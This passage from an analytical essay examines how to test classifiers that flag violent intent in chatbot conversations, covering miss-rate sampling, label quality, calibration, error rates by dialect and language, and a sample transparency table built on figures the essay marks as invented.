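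Reading mostly flagged conversations doesn't help testers find what a classifier misses. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked by hand some of what their detectors had flagged in real chats. They point out that this check cannot show how much the detectors missed. A better method is to sample conversations that score below the alert threshold, most heavily just below it, where misses are most likely.

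The Ash researchers had an AI judge read every conversation four times. At first, clinicians checked any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and that Ash's own safety classifier had not caught. That produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so the researchers raised the threshold to three flags out of four for the next batch. They could use the first batch to estimate what the higher threshold would miss. Clinicians found no at-risk users who had gone without crisis resources in the 318 conversations with only one or two flags, which puts the miss rate in that group below about 0.94%.

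An invented example with a million conversations shows what such sampling can and can't establish.

| Score band | Conversations | Reviewed | Real cases found | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Just below it | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 | about 20 |
| All the rest | 989,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 to 989 |

The classifier caught 50 of 70 cases (71%) if the bottom band contains none, but 50 of 1,059 (about 5%) if that band contains as many as the rule of three allows. Even if reviewers read ten times as many conversations from the bottom band and found no cases, it could still contain up to 99.

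Testers need cases they know to be real or realistic. Where courts have released past attackers' chats, testers can run them through the classifier. They can also slip constructed cases into the reviewers' queue without warning. This tests the classifier and the reviewers together, but only on the kinds of cases the testers thought to include.

### Labels when nobody learns the outcome

If the police visit a flagged user and no violence follows, nobody can tell whether the flag was right, because the visit may have prevented the violence. A tester then has no true answer to compare the flag with.

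American courts have the same gap when they use risk scores to decide whom to hold before trial, because nobody learns what the people in custody would have done if released. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) argues that the gap is too small to account for the scores' poor performance. If 3% of defendants would be rearrested for violence, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, but current tools have ratios of 2 to 6, according to published evidence. Even if the true rate were 6%, a flag would need a ratio of about 16.

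That is convincing for courts, but it would be less convincing for a chat company's police reports. A company reports very few people, and intervention is most likely to change the outcomes of the people it reports. It therefore has to use other labels, each with its own defect.

| Label | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Whether trained assessors find the chat worrying | They read the same text as the classifier and may make the same mistakes |
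| Behaviour in the text | Whether the user did something specific, such as asking where a person they had threatened would be | The behaviour may be innocent |
| Evidence of preparation | Whether police found, say, a weapon and a list of names | It exists only for people whom somebody checked |
| Later violence | Whether the person attacked anyone | It is very rare, and intervening can prevent it |

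Expert ratings are the easiest to collect, but raters disagree. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* includes a disputed label on a passage in which a chatbot begs a user to put down a knife. The passage was labeled as discouraging violence against others, although the user seems to have been in danger of self-harm. *GLiGuard* cites a test set that counts a question about how to avoid getting drawn into illegal gambling as unsafe. GLiGuard's developers conclude that a meaningful share of their classifier's apparent errors come from doubtful labels. This example supports their conclusion, although they have an interest in reaching it.

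Wrong labels do the most damage when real cases are rare. Suppose one chat in 10,000 is really dangerous, and raters mistakenly mark one harmless chat in 200 as dangerous. A random sample will then contain about 50 mislabelled chats for every real case, and most of the chats flagged by a classifier that matched those labels perfectly would be harmless. At least two people should therefore read every chat labelled dangerous, and a third should settle disagreements.

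Labelling behaviour avoids some of the guesswork. Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft wanted to monitor chatbots for psychological harm, but such harm depends on the user and may take months to appear, so they labelled what the chatbot does. Before building any detector, they fixed definitions of eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and encouraging users to invade someone's privacy. An AI judge then labelled 47,062 AI-written replies and agreed with a human annotator on 92.4% of the labels that the annotator checked. GPT-5.4.2, their usual judge, did not reliably return verdicts on the privacy behaviour, so they used another model for it. The same problem is likely when AI is used to label violent chats, so evaluations should count the cases where the model returns no verdict.

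For violence, the label could be "asked for the whereabouts of a person they had threatened". Two raters can usually agree on whether a user did this, and it is common enough to test for. Precision would then be the share of flagged users who did it, and a company shouldn't present that as the share who are dangerous.

Outcomes can still be useful for testing. Pollanen cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used the fact that American courts assign defendants almost at random to stricter or more lenient judges. They estimated that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. A chat company could likewise assign flagged accounts to reviewers at random and compare outcomes for accounts handled by strict and lenient reviewers. Attacks would be too rare to compare, but renewed threats or complaints from victims might be common enough.

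### What a score of 0.9 means

People tend to read a classifier's score of 0.9 as a 90% chance, which is correct only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the accounts with that score are real cases.

A classifier calibrated at one base rate is no longer calibrated when the base rate changes. If half the chats in the test set were threats, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and because the prior odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 9. Where one chat in 10,000 is a threat, the same score gives odds of 9 × 1/9,999, or about 1 to 1,100. A reviewer would see a score of 0.9 for a chat with less than a 0.1% chance of being a real threat.

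Developers can correct this by rescaling the scores to fit the population where they will use the classifier. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps people in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio at every threshold unchanged. The scores become more accurate estimates of risk, but the classifier gets no better at telling dangerous people from harmless ones.

Pollanen also drafted a sample warning label for the risk reports that judges read, stating that a "high violence risk" flag does not mean the defendant will be violent and is correct about one time in nine. A company that tracked the outcomes of its past reports to the police could print a similar warning on each new one, so the officer at Tom's door would know how often such reports had been right.

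### Error rates by dialect, language and diagnosis

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Pollanen analyzed public data on COMPAS, a risk score used in Florida courts, and found that it wrongly marked 4.9% of white defendants and 14.2% of Black defendants as high risk for violence. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors on average, but their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high.

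Pollanen explains how a modest difference in records can become a large difference in errors. In Pollanen's worked example, two groups have the same rate of violence, and a tool flags anyone with enough of ten risk markers. Among harmless people, each marker is present in 15% of the first group and 35% of the second, because the police watch the second group more closely. The false positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second. If 3% of each group are violent, 64% of the flags are right in the first group and 11% in the second. The COMPAS figures fit this explanation but don't prove that policing caused the gap.

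In chats, the markers are words and topics. Harmless people who probably use more of them include speakers of a dialect with many violent figures of speech, people writing in a second language who don't know its softer phrases, autistic users with an intense interest in weapons, and people with obsessive thoughts about harming someone. Mohammad and Bayazıt warn that their training data was mostly English and that a classifier can pick up accidental links between a style of writing and harm. They recommend checking error rates by group.

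A company often doesn't know which group a user belongs to, and it shouldn't guess at diagnoses from people's chats. It can instead pay volunteers from each group to write harmless chats of the six difficult kinds, or have native speakers rewrite the same chats in other dialects and languages. If none of 300 harmless chats from a group were flagged, the rule of three would show that the false positive rate on such chats is below 1%. Comparing two groups whose rates are both around 1% would take several thousand chats from each.

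### Whole accounts, and a threshold for each action

Tests also need long conversations, to show how much a classifier misses when it reads only the latest messages. The scam researchers used 83 real romance scams with a median length of 469 messages. A classifier that read only the last six messages recognised 48% of them. Their own detector, which keeps a running summary, recognised all 83, half of them within six messages of the start. All of these conversations were scams, so they couldn't be used to measure false alarms. On a mixed set of shorter conversations, the six-message classifier raised no false alarms, while the detector with a summary wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones.

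The way software combines message scores matters too. Corll points out that if it averages them, twenty messages that each score 0.5 get the same result as one. Corll's formula starts from the highest score and adds up to 0.45 depending on the share of messages that look suspicious, then adds more for variety and escalation. Four messages at 0.5 then score 0.95, above the alert threshold of 0.7.

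Adding up suspicion in this way helps detect a fixation that grows over weeks, but it can also flag a crime novelist who writes suspicious messages week after week. A test should therefore run on whole accounts, including ordinary messages about recipes and homework, and report what share of harmless accounts the software flags at least once in, say, six months.

Each response then needs its own threshold. With the invented figures used earlier, a careful answer was worthwhile if one user in 50,000 was dangerous, while an ordinary police visit was worthwhile only if about one in 50 was. Akpinar and colleagues set thresholds to suit each stage's purpose. Their faster first stage had to catch at least 90% of cases in the data used to set its threshold, and it passed 27% of the items to a slower AI judge. On the final test, the two stages together caught 76% of cases, and 86% of their flags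 were correct.

Different dangers may also need different rules. In Flynt's simulation, a rule that required two separate signals could not catch the careless employee, who exposed a password once and did nothing else wrong. A person should read the chat as soon as a user names a victim and a day, but should wait for several signs when a user broods about a manager.

Developers should fix every threshold before the final test and check it again when the software or its users change. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from one detector, as if every tool were new, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% at the same threshold.

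### A table that a company could publish

The figures below are invented and cover six months at a service with 100 million accounts. A "case" is an account whose user stated an intent to harm an identifiable person.

| What the company reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accounts the software flagged | 200,000 (forecast: 150,000) |
| Flagged accounts that reviewers judged to be cases | 4,000, or 2% of flags |
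| Harmless accounts flagged | 196,000, or about 1 in 500 |
| Accounts just below the threshold | 500,000, of which staff reviewed 5,000 and found 10 cases, so about 1,000 in all |
| All other accounts | 99.3 million, of which staff reviewed 30,000 and found no cases, so at most about 9,900 |
| Share of all cases that the software caught | Between 27% and 80% |
| False positive rate on difficult harmless chats | 4% overall, 9% for fiction, 6% for victims seeking safety |
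| False positive rate by language, on translations of the same chats | 4% in English, 11% in the worst of 12 languages |
| Accounts reported to the police | 400 |
| What the police had found after 90 days | Preparation in 60 cases, a threat but no preparation in 140, nothing in 100, no answer in 100 |
| Share of reports that led to evidence of preparation | Between 15% and 40% |

The two rows with wide ranges are the most useful. The software caught 4,000 of 5,000 cases, or 80%, if the other 99.3 million accounts contained none, and 4,000 of about 14,900, or 27%, if they contained as many as the sample allows. The police found preparation in 60 of 400 reports, or 15%, but the share would be 40% if they had also found it in all 100 unanswered reports. A company that published only the 80% and the 40% would be reporting the best case for both.

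Producing the table intrudes on users' privacy, because staff have to read 35,000 unflagged accounts. The Ash researchers used only conversations from people who had agreed to share them for research. A chat company could do the same, although people planning an attack seem unlikely to agree.

Publishing error rates would not show attackers which wording gets past the software, even if they learned from this table that it misses at least a fifth of cases. Companies may also object that publishing the rates would help attackers. OpenAI's planned safety report could include every row except the last two without help from the police.
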